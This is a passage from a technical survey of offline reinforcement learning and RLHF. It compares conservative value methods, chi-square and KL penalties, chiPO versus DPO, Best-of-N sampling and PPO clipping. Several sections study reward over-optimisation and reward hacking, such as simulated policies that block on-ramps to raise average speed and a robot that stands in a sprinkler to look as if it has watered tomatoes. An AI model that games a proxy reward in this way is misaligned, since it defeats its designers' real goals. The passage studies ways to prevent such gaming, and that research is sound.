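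The scores show where this mattered most:

| Task and data | Imitation | BEAR | BRAC | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, mediocre policy | 6.6 | 33.2 | 81.3 | 79.2 |
| Hopper, mixture of policies | 11.8 | 25.3 | 0.8 | 48.6 |
| Hopper, random and expert | 10.1 | 10.1 | 11.1 | 110.5 |
| Ant robot in a medium maze | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 61.2 |
| Robot hand with a pen, imitated demonstrations | 56.9 | 26.5 | −2.5 | 39.2 |

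CQL performed about as well as BRAC on data from a single policy and much better on some mixed data, but it did worse than plain imitation on the last task.

Kumar and colleagues prove that, without function approximation, CQL's best policy maximises its return in a model built from the log, minus a penalty proportional to its average χ². This fits Buckman and colleagues' description of CQL as proximal, because the penalty for a fixed α does not shrink as the log grows. A policy that always takes good actions has a χ² of 1 if those actions make up half the log, and 9 if they make up a tenth. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports that, on mixtures of random and expert data, CQL got worse as the random share rose. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to reduce this excess pessimism by basing the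 values more on logged trajectories and less on the learned policy's choices. It reports strong results on 22 of 29 D4RL tasks.

Model-based methods learn to predict the next state and reward, then train the policy on simulated experience. They apply a similar penalty by subtracting from the reward where the predictions are uncertain. MOPO and MOReL, both from 2020, are the standard examples. *Moment Matching Q-Learning* (2026) groups them with methods that detect unfamiliar states and actions. Their protection depends on the uncertainty estimate. If that estimate is low where the model is wrong about the shortcut, the policy incurs little or no penalty for taking it.

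### Learning only from logged actions

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids asking about unseen actions at all. It learns a state value V(s) from the Q values of logged actions and uses r + γV(s′) as the target for Q. To get V, it minimises

E[ |τ − 1(Q(s,a) < V(s))| · (Q(s,a) − V(s))² ]

where 1(·) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.5, V is the average value of the logged actions, as in the one-step method. As τ approaches 1, V approaches the value of the best logged action.

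In the earlier version of C, μ takes an action worth 2 in 10% of visits and one worth 0 in the rest. With τ = 0.9, V(C) is 1, so continuing from A looks worth 0.81 and the policy wrongly stops. With τ = 0.95, V(C) is about 1.36, so continuing looks worth 1.10 and the policy correctly continues. But a high τ also gives more weight to logged actions whose values are too high by luck, so the optimizer's curse returns among those actions.

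After learning the values, IQL still needs a policy. It usually imitates the logged actions with weights of e^((Q − V)/λ), a method called advantage-weighted regression (AWR). With unlimited data, the learned policy is proportional to μ(a|s) e^((Q − V)/λ). *CAWR* (Hu, 2025) shows that this policy can be too cautious when most logged actions are poor. If μ takes the better of two actions 1% of the time and that action's value is higher by 1, λ = 0.5 raises its probability only to about 7%. With λ = 0.1 the probability is over 99%, but the few records of the better action then carry nearly all the weight.

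In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) compared three ways of learning values, including IQL, and three ways of extracting policies from them, using 15,488 training runs. The extraction method often affected performance more than the value-learning method. Maximising Q with an imitation penalty, much as TD3+BC does, was at least as good as AWR in 15 of 16 settings. On a walking task with varied exploratory data, it scored 191 and AWR scored 99, both using the same IQL values.

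AWR can't move beyond the range of the logged actions, and a few records with large weights can cause overfitting. Because its weights are never negative, a very flexible network can also raise the probability of every logged action, good or bad. The same happens with IPS when all rewards are positive.

Park and colleagues also compared learned policies with expert policies that approximate the best actions. When they continued training with new experience, the learned policies often got no closer to the expert on states like those in the log, and improved only on the states they reached. Errors in unfamiliar states were therefore often the main limit on performance. Data that covered more states helped even when the logged actions were noisier. Their finding about extraction did not hold in a large maze with rare rewards and long trajectories, where learning the values was harder than extracting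 a policy from them.

### Long horizons and larger datasets

In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested whether standard methods could solve such long tasks given enough data. They generated up to a billion steps for each of four simulated robot tasks, including one with eight cubes to move and a giant maze for a humanoid, whereas typical offline datasets have about a million steps. The data covered the tasks well, and the methods did not have to interpret images. But none of the four methods they tried, including IQL, solved all four tasks, and all of them failed completely on the cube task. Enlarging the networks up to 35-fold, to 591 million parameters, helped on some tasks but was not enough.

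They blame errors that build up over many bootstrapped updates. To isolate the effect, they built a "combination lock" with up to 4,096 states in a row. In each state, one of two actions moves forward and the other returns to the start. The data covered both actions everywhere, so extrapolation to unseen actions could not be the cause. They compared ordinary Q-learning with a version whose targets add up 64 logged rewards before using a learned value:

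y = r_0 + γr_1 + … + γ^63 r_63 + γ^64 max_a Q(s_64,a)

As the lock got longer, the ordinary version's performance fell faster than the 64-step version's. The two versions had similar errors relative to their own targets, but the ordinary version's errors relative to the true values were much larger and grew with distance from the goal. Without discounting, a bias of 0.01 in every update would add up to about 41 over 4,096 single-step updates, but only to 0.64 over 64 updates of 64 steps each. Conservatism does not address this accumulated bias, because conservatism concerns actions that are missing from the log.

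Longer targets also substantially improved results on many of the robot tasks. But the added rewards come from μ's actions, so the method assumes that μ behaves nearly optimally over short stretches. Park and colleagues also split the policy into one part that chooses an intermediate goal and another that chooses actions to reach it. Their method, SHARSA, draws possible goals from a flow model, a generative model flexible enough to represent several quite different choices, and picks the one with the highest value. It learns the values of μ's behaviour and selects among choices that μ might have made, so it resembles the one-step method and BCQ. SHARSA and a variant of it were the only methods to make real progress on all four tasks, but neither mastered them all. Adding a flow policy alone did not substantially improve how one of the standard methods scaled.

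The two studies by Park and colleagues are compatible if the main limit on performance depends on the task. With short horizons and ordinary datasets, improving how the policy is extracted may help more than improving the value estimates. On long tasks with plentiful data and a flexible policy, errors in the value estimates become the main limit.

Two papers also suggest that value errors still matter. In maze tasks, *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that an ordinary network gave high values to places close to the goal in a straight line, even when a wall stood in between. A network structured to represent travel times between states reduced the problem. In robot learning, *Robo-ValueRL* (2026) found that value functions that tracked progress smoothly and reacted to mistakes led to more successful policies. It compared only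 a few variants, so it shows a link between value quality and success but does not establish how much of the remaining failure comes from the values.

Benchmarks make progress hard to judge. In 2024, Park and colleagues described D4RL's walking tasks as relatively simple and saturated, and in 2025 they noted that most research still used datasets of one to five million steps. Choi and colleagues' 2026 experiments used nine of those walking tasks. A higher score on them doesn't show whether a method can handle a task with thousands of steps.

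## Chi-square penalties against errors in a learned reward

Chatbot training usually treats a whole response as one action, so there is no bootstrapping to spread errors from state to state. The main danger is errors in the learned reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a network learns to predict their choices, and further training raises the score this network gives to the language model's responses.

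In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) introduced the term over-optimisation for what can go wrong when a model is trained against a learned reward. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained language models against less reliable reward models. The true score began to fall once the KL divergence from the original model grew too large, according to the summary in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024).

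The standard safeguard subtracts β times this KL divergence from the reward, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Huang and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is too weak and that χ² divergence is a better measure of how far to trust a reward model.

### How reward errors grow

Let Δ = r̂ − r be the reward model's error on a response, and let ε² be its mean square under μ, the model that generated the training responses. The average error under a new policy π is then

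|E_π[Δ]| = |E_μ[wΔ]| ≤ √E_μ[w²] · √E_μ[Δ²] = ε√(1 + χ²)

The middle step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If ε is 0.05, the reward model can misjudge a policy with χ² = 3 by at most 0.1, and one with χ² = 99 by at most 0.5. (Comparisons between responses reveal only differences in reward, so the full proof for preference data applies the same step to the error in those differences.)

Now choose the policy π̂ that maximises the learned reward minus βχ²/2. The factor of one half makes this penalty agree with β·KL for small changes to the policy. For any other policy π*, the same argument as in the pessimism inequality gives

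V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ ε√(1 + χ²(π*)) + βχ²(π*)/2 + [ ε√(1 + χ²(π̂)) − βχ²(π̂)/2 ]

The term in brackets is the only one that depends on the learned policy. Its positive part grows like the square root of χ² and its negative part grows like χ² itself, so the penalty eventually wins. The bracket never exceeds β/2 + ε²/(2β), however far π̂ moves from μ. With β = ε/√(1 + χ²(π*)), the whole bound becomes

V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ 2ε√(1 + χ²(π*))

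The data therefore need to cover only π*, as in other pessimistic methods. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that no algorithm that knows only μ, the reward model and ε can improve on this guarantee by more than a constant factor.

### Why KL gives less protection

As with penalties on the density ratio, the best policy's weights grow exponentially with the learned reward under KL but only linearly under χ². If rewards lie between 0 and R, the largest possible weight is about e^(R/β) under KL and 1 + R/β under χ². With R = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 22,000 under KL and 11 under χ².

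A KL penalty does cancel some of the error. By a standard inequality of Donsker and Varadhan,

E_π[Δ] − β·KL ≤ β log E_μ[e^(Δ/β)]

But the right-hand side depends on the average exponential of the error, which can be very large even when ε is small. Suppose the reward model overrates one response in 10,000 by 1 and is otherwise exact, so ε is 0.01. With β = 0.1, the error left over after the penalty is at most 0.12 for KL and 0.05 for χ². With β = 0.05, the KL bound rises to 0.54 and the χ² bound falls to 0.026.

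For unbounded rewards, the right-hand side can be infinite. Kwa and colleagues study rewards that are heavy-tailed under μ, meaning the chance of a reward above t falls more slowly than any exponential. They prove that for such rewards, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If the heavy tail comes from the reward model's errors, such a policy may be no more useful than the original model. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

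For example, suppose a learned reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³. A policy that raises the chance of a reward above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand adds about 1.5 to its average reward. The KL divergence is only 0.013, but χ² is about 1,000. Raising the chance of a reward above a million to one in a million also adds about 1.5, with a KL divergence of 0.00003 and a χ² of about a million. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a χ² penalty prevents unlimited gains of this kind if the errors have finite variance, but not necessarily if the variance is infinite.

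Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in practice. They scored 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat with Starling 7B, an open reward model, and the scores looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. If 1% of responses used the highest-scoring sequence they found, the average reward would rise by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of 13.35. They searched only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, so they can't rule out rarer failures.

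Kwa and colleagues also prove that a KL penalty works well when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. This seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that true quality falls. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors and quality are not independent, because responses that exploit a reward model's mistakes also tend to be bad in other ways.

### From DPO to χPO

Many developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It starts from the Bradley–Terry model of human choice, in which people prefer response a to response b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The best KL-regularised policy has weights proportional to e^(r/β), so taking logarithms gives

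r(x,a) = β log w(x,a) + Z(x)

where Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt x. It therefore cancels when we compare two responses. Replacing the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry model with this expression gives DPO's objective:

maximise Σ log σ( β log w₊ − β log w₋ )

Here w₊ is the weight of the response people preferred and w₋ is the weight of the one they rejected. The language model acts as its own reward model, and training needs no new responses. But DPO solves the same KL-regularised problem, so it has the same weakness.

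Huang and colleagues repeat the derivation with a different penalty. For a penalty βE_μ[f(w)], where f is convex, the best policy satisfies r = βf′(w) + Z, provided its weights w stay above zero. A pure χ² penalty, f(w) = (w − 1)²/2, violates this condition because it gives zero weight to every response below some reward. Responses with quite different rewards can then all have zero weight, so their rewards cannot be recovered from the policy.

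Their solution is to add the KL penalty back:

f(w) = (w − 1)²/2 + w log w

f′(w) = w + log w

As w approaches zero, log w falls without limit, so every response keeps some probability. The KL term has no other role in the theory, and multiplying it by any positive number up to 1 leaves the guarantee unchanged. The resulting method, χ²-preference optimisation (χPO), replaces log w in DPO's objective with w + log w and clips the resulting difference between the two responses to between −2R and 2R.

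If one response has a weight of 1 and another response to the same prompt has a reward higher by 1, DPO with β = 0.1 represents this difference by giving the better response a weight of about 22,000. With the same β, χPO gives it a weight of only 8.8.

For a finite class of policies Π and n comparisons, Huang and colleagues prove that χPO's loss relative to a policy π* is at most of order

V_max · e^(2R) · √( (1 + χ²(π*)) ln(|Π|/δ) / n )

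where V_max limits the differences in reward that the policies can represent. The factor e^(2R) comes from the Bradley–Terry model. When people almost always prefer one response to another, their choices say little about how much better it is. The guarantee also requires Π to contain the best policy for the penalised problem, and β has to suit π*. It doesn't extend to human preferences that can run in circles, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. For such preferences, they prove that covering one good policy is not enough for any algorithm.

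### A four-action example

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a single prompt and four possible responses. One response is safe, with a reward of 0.5, and μ produces it half the time. Two others are rare. One has a reward of 1 and the other a reward of 0, but the learner is not told which. The fourth always has a reward of 0.

Suppose there are 100 comparisons and μ gives each rare response with probability 0.5%. There is a 13% chance that neither appears among the 200 responses. Both possible reward functions then fit the data equally well, and the learner may pick the wrong one. With β = 0.1, the resulting policies are:

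| Response | True reward | Learned reward | μ | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 40.1% | 93.4% |
| Rare and good | 1 | 0 | 0.5% | 0.003% | 0.04% |
| Rare and bad | 0 | 1 | 0.5% | 59.6% | 2.9% |
| Always worthless | 0 | 0 | 49% | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| True value of policy | | | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.47 |

No method could identify the rare good response from these data, but a cautious method should at least learn to give the safe response. DPO instead does worse than μ, even though both methods start from the same wrong reward function.

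In this example, DPO also makes every response in the data less likely, including the safe one, and the lost probability goes to a response that nobody has judged. Several research groups have noticed DPO lowering the probability of both preferred and rejected responses.

A stronger KL penalty helps here. At β = 0.22, roughly its best setting, DPO gives the safe response 83% of the time and has a value of 0.42. χPO, at its best setting of about β = 0.07, gives the safe response 96% of the time and has a value of 0.48. Huang and colleagues also construct a more elaborate problem in which DPO cannot compete with the safe choice at any β.

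### Tests on language models

Huang and colleagues tested χPO by training Pythia, a language model with a billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won, averaged over three training runs, with standard errors:

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
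| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

The first row is a standard setup for DPO, and the two methods' results there are too close to separate. χPO's advantage appears when the penalty is weak or training is long. Part of the gap arises because χPO adds a χ² penalty to DPO's KL penalty, so it restricts the policy more at the same β. The results show that χPO tolerates poor settings much better than DPO, but not that it produces better summaries than a well-tuned DPO.

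An independent test gave a similar result. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on the same kind of summaries and scored its outputs with a gold reward model. At β = 0.01, χPO was the only existing method they tried that avoided over-optimisation. The others' performance peaked after 30–40% of the data and then got worse.

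χPO did less well in their tests on general conversation, which used β = 0.05 and a single pass through the data. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, it won 67.2% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, against 71.1% for DPO. It also scored lower on MT-Bench, 5.09 against 5.39, but higher on AlpacaEval, with 6.85% of comparisons won against 5.81%. A stronger penalty can hold a model back when over-optimisation is not yet a problem.

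Nguyen and colleagues trace DPO's weakness to measuring distance only on responses from μ. Near μ, its objective acts like a KL penalty, but once the policy has moved away, the objective can push probability towards responses outside the data without penalising the shift. Their method multiplies each pair's update by the clipped importance weights of its two responses. As those responses become unlikely under the new policy, the updates shrink and training in effect stops early. The method won 74.0% of the comparisons on the Anthropic data and scored 5.44 on MT-Bench, but it trailed χPO on AlpacaEval with 6.33%.

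### Pessimism when choosing among samples

A reward model can also improve responses without further training. Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from a language model and returns the one with the highest learned reward. A larger N makes the sample more likely to contain an excellent response, but also more likely to contain one that the reward model badly overrates.

Choosing among N samples can't make any response more than N times as likely as it was under μ, so 1 + χ² is at most N, and the inequality for reward errors limits the average error to ε√N. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that the loss can grow at this rate. Even with the best N, Best-of-N can only guarantee a loss of order (Cε²)^(1/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, where C is 1 + χ² for the policy it is compared with. A χ² penalty achieves a loss of order (Cε²)^(1/2). With C = 4 and ε = 0.01, these expressions are about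 0.074 and 0.02.

Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, draws N responses and finds the number λ for which the average of

w = max(0, (r̂ − λ)/β)

is 1. It then goes through the responses and accepts each with a probability proportional to w. This approximates a draw from the best χ²-regularised policy. Suppose that 999 of 1,000 responses have a learned reward of 0.5, one has a learned reward of 1, and β is 0.1. Best-of-N always returns the exceptional response. The pessimistic method gives it a weight of about 6, so it returns that response only 0.6% of the time. If the high score is genuine, this caution wastes a good answer.

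Because the weights are limited, the method also needs only on the order of R/β samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, while the same procedure with a KL penalty can need about e^(R/β). Once the method has enough samples, drawing more can't push the loss above its guaranteed limit.

Huang, Block and colleagues tested both methods on mathematics and science questions, drawing up to 8,192 responses per question from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Best-of-N with the weakest reward model lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to Phi-3-Mini alone, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model, Best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant. The comparison also favours the pessimistic method, because the researchers reported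 its best β but kept N fixed for Best-of-N.

They suggest that the differences are small because answers to these questions are either right or wrong. The best policy therefore spreads its probability over the correct answers in the same proportions as μ, so its average weight equals its largest weight. In that case, Best-of-N with a well-chosen N has nearly the best possible guarantee. They expect pessimism to have a larger advantage when quality comes in degrees, as it does for written proofs.

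### When the reward measures the wrong thing

The inequality for reward errors also applies to hand-written rewards that only approximate the designer's goal. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) call a reward a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions of a base policy, such as ordinary human behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy.

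In a traffic simulator, for instance, the goal is to reduce commuting time and the proxy is average speed. Under normal driving, commutes are shorter when average speed is higher. But a policy optimised for average speed makes self-driving cars block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flows freely while the blocked cars wait indefinitely.

Let ρ be the correlation, and let A and B be the true and proxy rewards, each rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. The difference B − ρA then has variance 1 − ρ². By the same Cauchy–Schwarz step as before, its average under a new policy is at most √((1 − ρ²)χ²), so

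E_π[A] ≥ (1/ρ) · ( E_π[B] − √((1 − ρ²)χ²) )

Here χ² compares how often the two policies visit each state and take each action. If ρ is 0.8 and χ² is 1, the true reward must improve whenever the proxy improves by more than 0.6 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the threshold is 1.2 standard deviations. The theorem suggests subtracting a multiple of √χ², rather than χ² itself, from the proxy. It doesn't guarantee that any policy will exceed the threshold. The designer also usually has to guess ρ, because the true reward is unknown.

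Penalising only differences between action probabilities is not enough when decisions come in sequence. In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' simulators, a policy controls insulin for patients with diabetes, and the proxy reward overweights the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy in its actions, but the patients' glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. A penalty on differences between the states the two policies visit increases with this drift. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in true reward. For a chatbot that gives one response to each prompt, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent.

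They tested both kinds in five settings: traffic, insulin, a pandemic simulator whose proxy ignores the political cost of lockdowns, RLHF with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward, and a grid in which a robot waters tomatoes. The robot's proxy reward is high when it stands in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered. Visit frequencies can't be calculated directly in the larger settings, so a second network estimated the ratios by learning to distinguish the two policies' behaviour.

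The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands:

| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Actions, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Actions, χ² | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
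| States, KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| States, χ² | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| States and actions, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| States and actions, χ² | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Any penalty is far better than none. In the pandemic and glucose simulators, including visited states in the penalty matters more than the choice of divergence, and penalties on actions alone did not meaningfully improve on the base policy.

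The evidence for χ² over KL is weaker. When the penalty covers both states and actions, χ² leads in all four settings, but its lead is clear only on the tomato grid. When it covers states alone, KL has the best result of any penalty in the pandemic simulator, −10.24 against −10.68 for χ², though its runs varied more. KL also leads in the traffic simulator, but its standard deviation there was 22.6, so at least one run must have gone badly wrong. In RLHF, the gap of 0.13 between χ² and KL is smaller than the variation between the KL runs.

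Laidlaw and colleagues also found that χ² penalties and penalties on visited states worked over a wider range of penalty strengths. This may matter more than the best scores, because they could identify those scores only by using the true reward, which their simulators supply.

### The case for KL

Some recent theory is kinder to KL, partly because it asks a different question. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, judge a policy by its reward minus its KL penalty, instead of by its reward alone. Their algorithm first subtracts an explicit error bound b from the learned reward, then chooses

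π(a|x) ∝ μ(a|x) e^((r̂ − b)/β)

By this standard, its loss shrinks like 1/n instead of the usual 1/√n, and the data need to cover only the best penalised policy. Some dependence on coverage is provably unavoidable under KL. So KL can work well alongside explicit pessimism but is a poor substitute for it.

Ji, Di and colleagues (2026) derive the rate for S contexts and A actions in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*. Let C be the largest weight of the best penalised policy. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the loss is of order SAC/(βn) when β is at least √(SAC/n), and √(SAC/n) when β is smaller. No algorithm can do substantially better. With SAC = 100 and n = 10,000 records, these rates give 0.01 for β = 1 and 0.1 for any β up to 0.1.

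An earlier guarantee for KL without pessimism carries an extra factor of e^(1/β), which is only 2.7 when β = 1 but about 22,000 when β = 0.1. A strong KL penalty may therefore be safe without pessimism, but a weak one needs it. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) proves that pessimism also achieves the 1/n rate with the forward KL divergence, which averages over μ's actions instead of π's.

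By the same standard, the χ² penalty requires neither pessimism nor coverage. Its weights change in proportion to the learned reward instead of exponentially, so the loss on the penalised objective is at most ε²/(2β) for any policy. Zhao and colleagues prove the corresponding 1/n rate for a family of penalties with this kind of curvature.

These fast rates give a weaker guarantee about the reward itself. A policy can be optimal for the penalised objective and still earn much less reward than the best policy the data could support, because the objective penalises moving away from μ. Reducing β narrows that gap but makes the fast rates worse.

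Explicit pessimism also requires a usable error bound. Few responses from a language model appear twice, so the bound can't come from counts. Zhao and colleagues point to heuristic approximations for neural networks. A χ² penalty needs only the probabilities that the old and new models give each response.

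## Trust regions and ratio clipping

Chi-square penalties and pessimism guard against errors in estimated rewards and values, while trust regions address an error that occurs even when every estimate is exact. In sequential decisions, a new policy reaches different states from the old one, and an objective that ignores this shift is accurate only for small policy changes. TRPO and PPO therefore limit how far each update moves the policy from the one that collected the latest data.

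### The performance difference identity

The advantage of an action measures how much better it is than the old policy's average behaviour in the same state:

A_old(s,a) = Q_old(s,a) − V_old(s)

Here V_old(s) is the old policy's value from state s, and Q_old(s,a) is the mean of r + γV_old(s′). If we follow a new policy π and add up the discounted advantages, the value terms cancel between consecutive steps:

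Σ_t γ^t [ r_t + γV_old(s_{t+1}) − V_old(s_t) ] = Σ_t γ^t r_t − V_old(s_0)

Averaging over π's trajectories gives the performance difference identity, which comes from *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002):

V(π) − V(π_old) = Σ_s ρ_π(s) Σ_a π(a|s) A_old(s,a)

where ρ_π(s) is the expected number of visits to s under π, with later visits discounted.

The identity is exact, but we don't know ρ_π until we run π. The surrogate objective uses the old policy's visits instead:

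L(π) = V(π_old) + Σ_s ρ_old(s) Σ_a π(a|s) A_old(s,a)

We can estimate the surrogate L by weighting each recorded advantage by w = π(a|s)/π_old(a|s). These weights correct for the difference in action probabilities between the two policies in each state, but not for the difference in how often they visit that state. At π = π_old, L has the same value and gradient as V, so a small enough step that raises L also raises V.

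Suppose a clinic's policy either gives a standard treatment, worth 1, or refers the patient to a specialist unit, where it chooses between a treatment worth 2 and one worth 0. The two decisions share parameters, so an update that increases referrals also worsens the choice in the specialist unit:

| Update | Patients referred | Of these, given the better treatment | Surrogate | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
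| None | 10% | 90% | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| A tenth of the step | 19% | 85% | 1.142 | 1.133 |
| Full step | 100% | 40% | 1.70 | 0.80 |

The surrogate counts the worse specialist care only for the 10% of patients whom the old policy referred, but the new policy refers everyone. The error is proportional to the product of the change in referrals and the change in specialist care. A step a tenth as long therefore has a hundredth of the error but a tenth of the predicted gain, so it helps even though the long step does harm.

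### How large an update can be

Kakade and Langford limited the step by making the new policy follow a greedier one with probability α and the old one otherwise. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and R, and all values are multiplied by 1 − γ to put them on the same scale. If 𝔸 is the greedier policy's advantage averaged over the states the old policy visits, setting α = (1 − γ)𝔸/(4R) guarantees an improvement of at least 𝔸²/(8R). With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and 𝔸 = 0.1, α is only 0.00025 and the guaranteed improvement is 0.00125.

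Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended this guarantee to any pair of policies. They measured the change in each state by the total variation distance, which is the amount of probability that moves between actions:

D(s) = ½ Σ_a |π(a|s) − π_old(a|s)|

If D_max is the largest such distance over all states and A_max the largest absolute advantage, then

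V(π) ≥ L(π) − [4γA_max/(1 − γ)²] · D_max²

The distance is squared because the surrogate is wrong only if the new policy differs from the old one both in how it reaches a state and in what it does there. A_max limits how much a bad action can reduce the return. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) reflects the number of steps at which the policy can depart from its old path, and the other reflects the number of later steps each departure affects.

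The penalty disappears when γ is 0, as in a contextual bandit, so the surrogate is exact there and estimating it amounts to ordinary IPS. All the over-optimisation in the earlier bandit examples came from estimation error, which this bound doesn't cover because it assumes exact advantages. In practice the advantages are estimates too. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) notes that approximation errors can corrupt policy updates even with unlimited data, and that no version of Kakade and Langford's method with function approximation keeps its per-step guarantee.

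With exact advantages, repeatedly maximising the lower bound can never make the policy worse. The bound equals V(π_old) at the old policy, so its maximum is at least V(π_old), and the new policy's true value is at least that maximum. But the penalty keeps the steps tiny. With γ = 0.99 and A_max = 1, the penalty coefficient is 39,600, so keeping the penalty below 0.1 means moving less than 0.16% of the probability in any state.

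TRPO instead maximises the surrogate while limiting the average KL divergence from the old policy to the new one over visited states. Limiting the divergence in every state would require too many constraints, and Schulman and colleagues found that limiting the average worked about as well. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later proved a bound on how much worse such an update can make the policy.

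### What PPO's clipping does

TRPO's constraint requires expensive second-order calculations. PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, needs only ordinary gradient steps. For each recorded action with estimated advantage Â, it maximises

min( wÂ, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Â )

where "clip" moves w to the nearest end of the range if it lies outside. The ratio w starts at 1 and changes as PPO makes several passes through the same batch. With the common setting ε = 0.2, there are four cases:

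| Advantage | Ratio w | Objective | Effect on the action's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Up to 1.2 | wÂ | Raises it |
| Positive | Above 1.2 | 1.2Â | None |
| Negative | 0.8 or more | wÂ | Lowers it |
| Negative | Below 0.8 | 0.8Â | None |

PPO's rule depends on the sign of the advantage, unlike weight truncation used to reduce variance. If a good action's ratio has fallen to 0.7, clipping alone would give a constant 0.8Â, with no gradient to restore the action's probability. PPO takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, here 0.7Â, which does have a gradient. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) tried clipping without the minimum in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* and found that it performed extremely badly.

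Schulman and colleagues tested PPO on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. PPO scored 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2, and the best version with a KL penalty instead scored 0.74. Using neither clipping nor a penalty lowered the score much further, to −0.39, because on one task the policy became far worse than random.

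Once a record's ratio leaves the allowed range in the direction that improves the objective, clipping sets that record's gradient to zero, but the ratio can still move further out. All records share the policy's parameters, so gradients from other records can move it. Many optimisers also use momentum, so the record's own earlier gradients can keep moving it. Wang and colleagues observed ratios above 4 on almost all their benchmark tasks, although the upper limit was 1.2. Over a million samples, the condition for a clipped ratio to move further out held 25% to 45% of the time, depending on the task.

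Keeping the ratio in range would not be enough either, because the ratio measures only the change in the recorded action's probability. Suppose the old policy gives three actions probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, and the record contains the first. A new policy with 50%, 50% and 0% has a ratio of exactly 1 for that record, even though it has moved 25% of the probability from the third action to the second and the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one is infinite. Wang and colleagues' version of PPO uses the KL divergence to determine when to clip, and reverses the gradient beyond the limit to push the policy back. They report better final performance and faster learning than with the original PPO.

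### Moving and fixed anchors

A trust region moves to the new policy after each update, while an offline penalty continues to measure distance from μ, the policy that collected the data. This difference matters less online, because each new policy collects its own data. Offline, a long series of small updates, each within its trust region, can take the policy far from the logged data.

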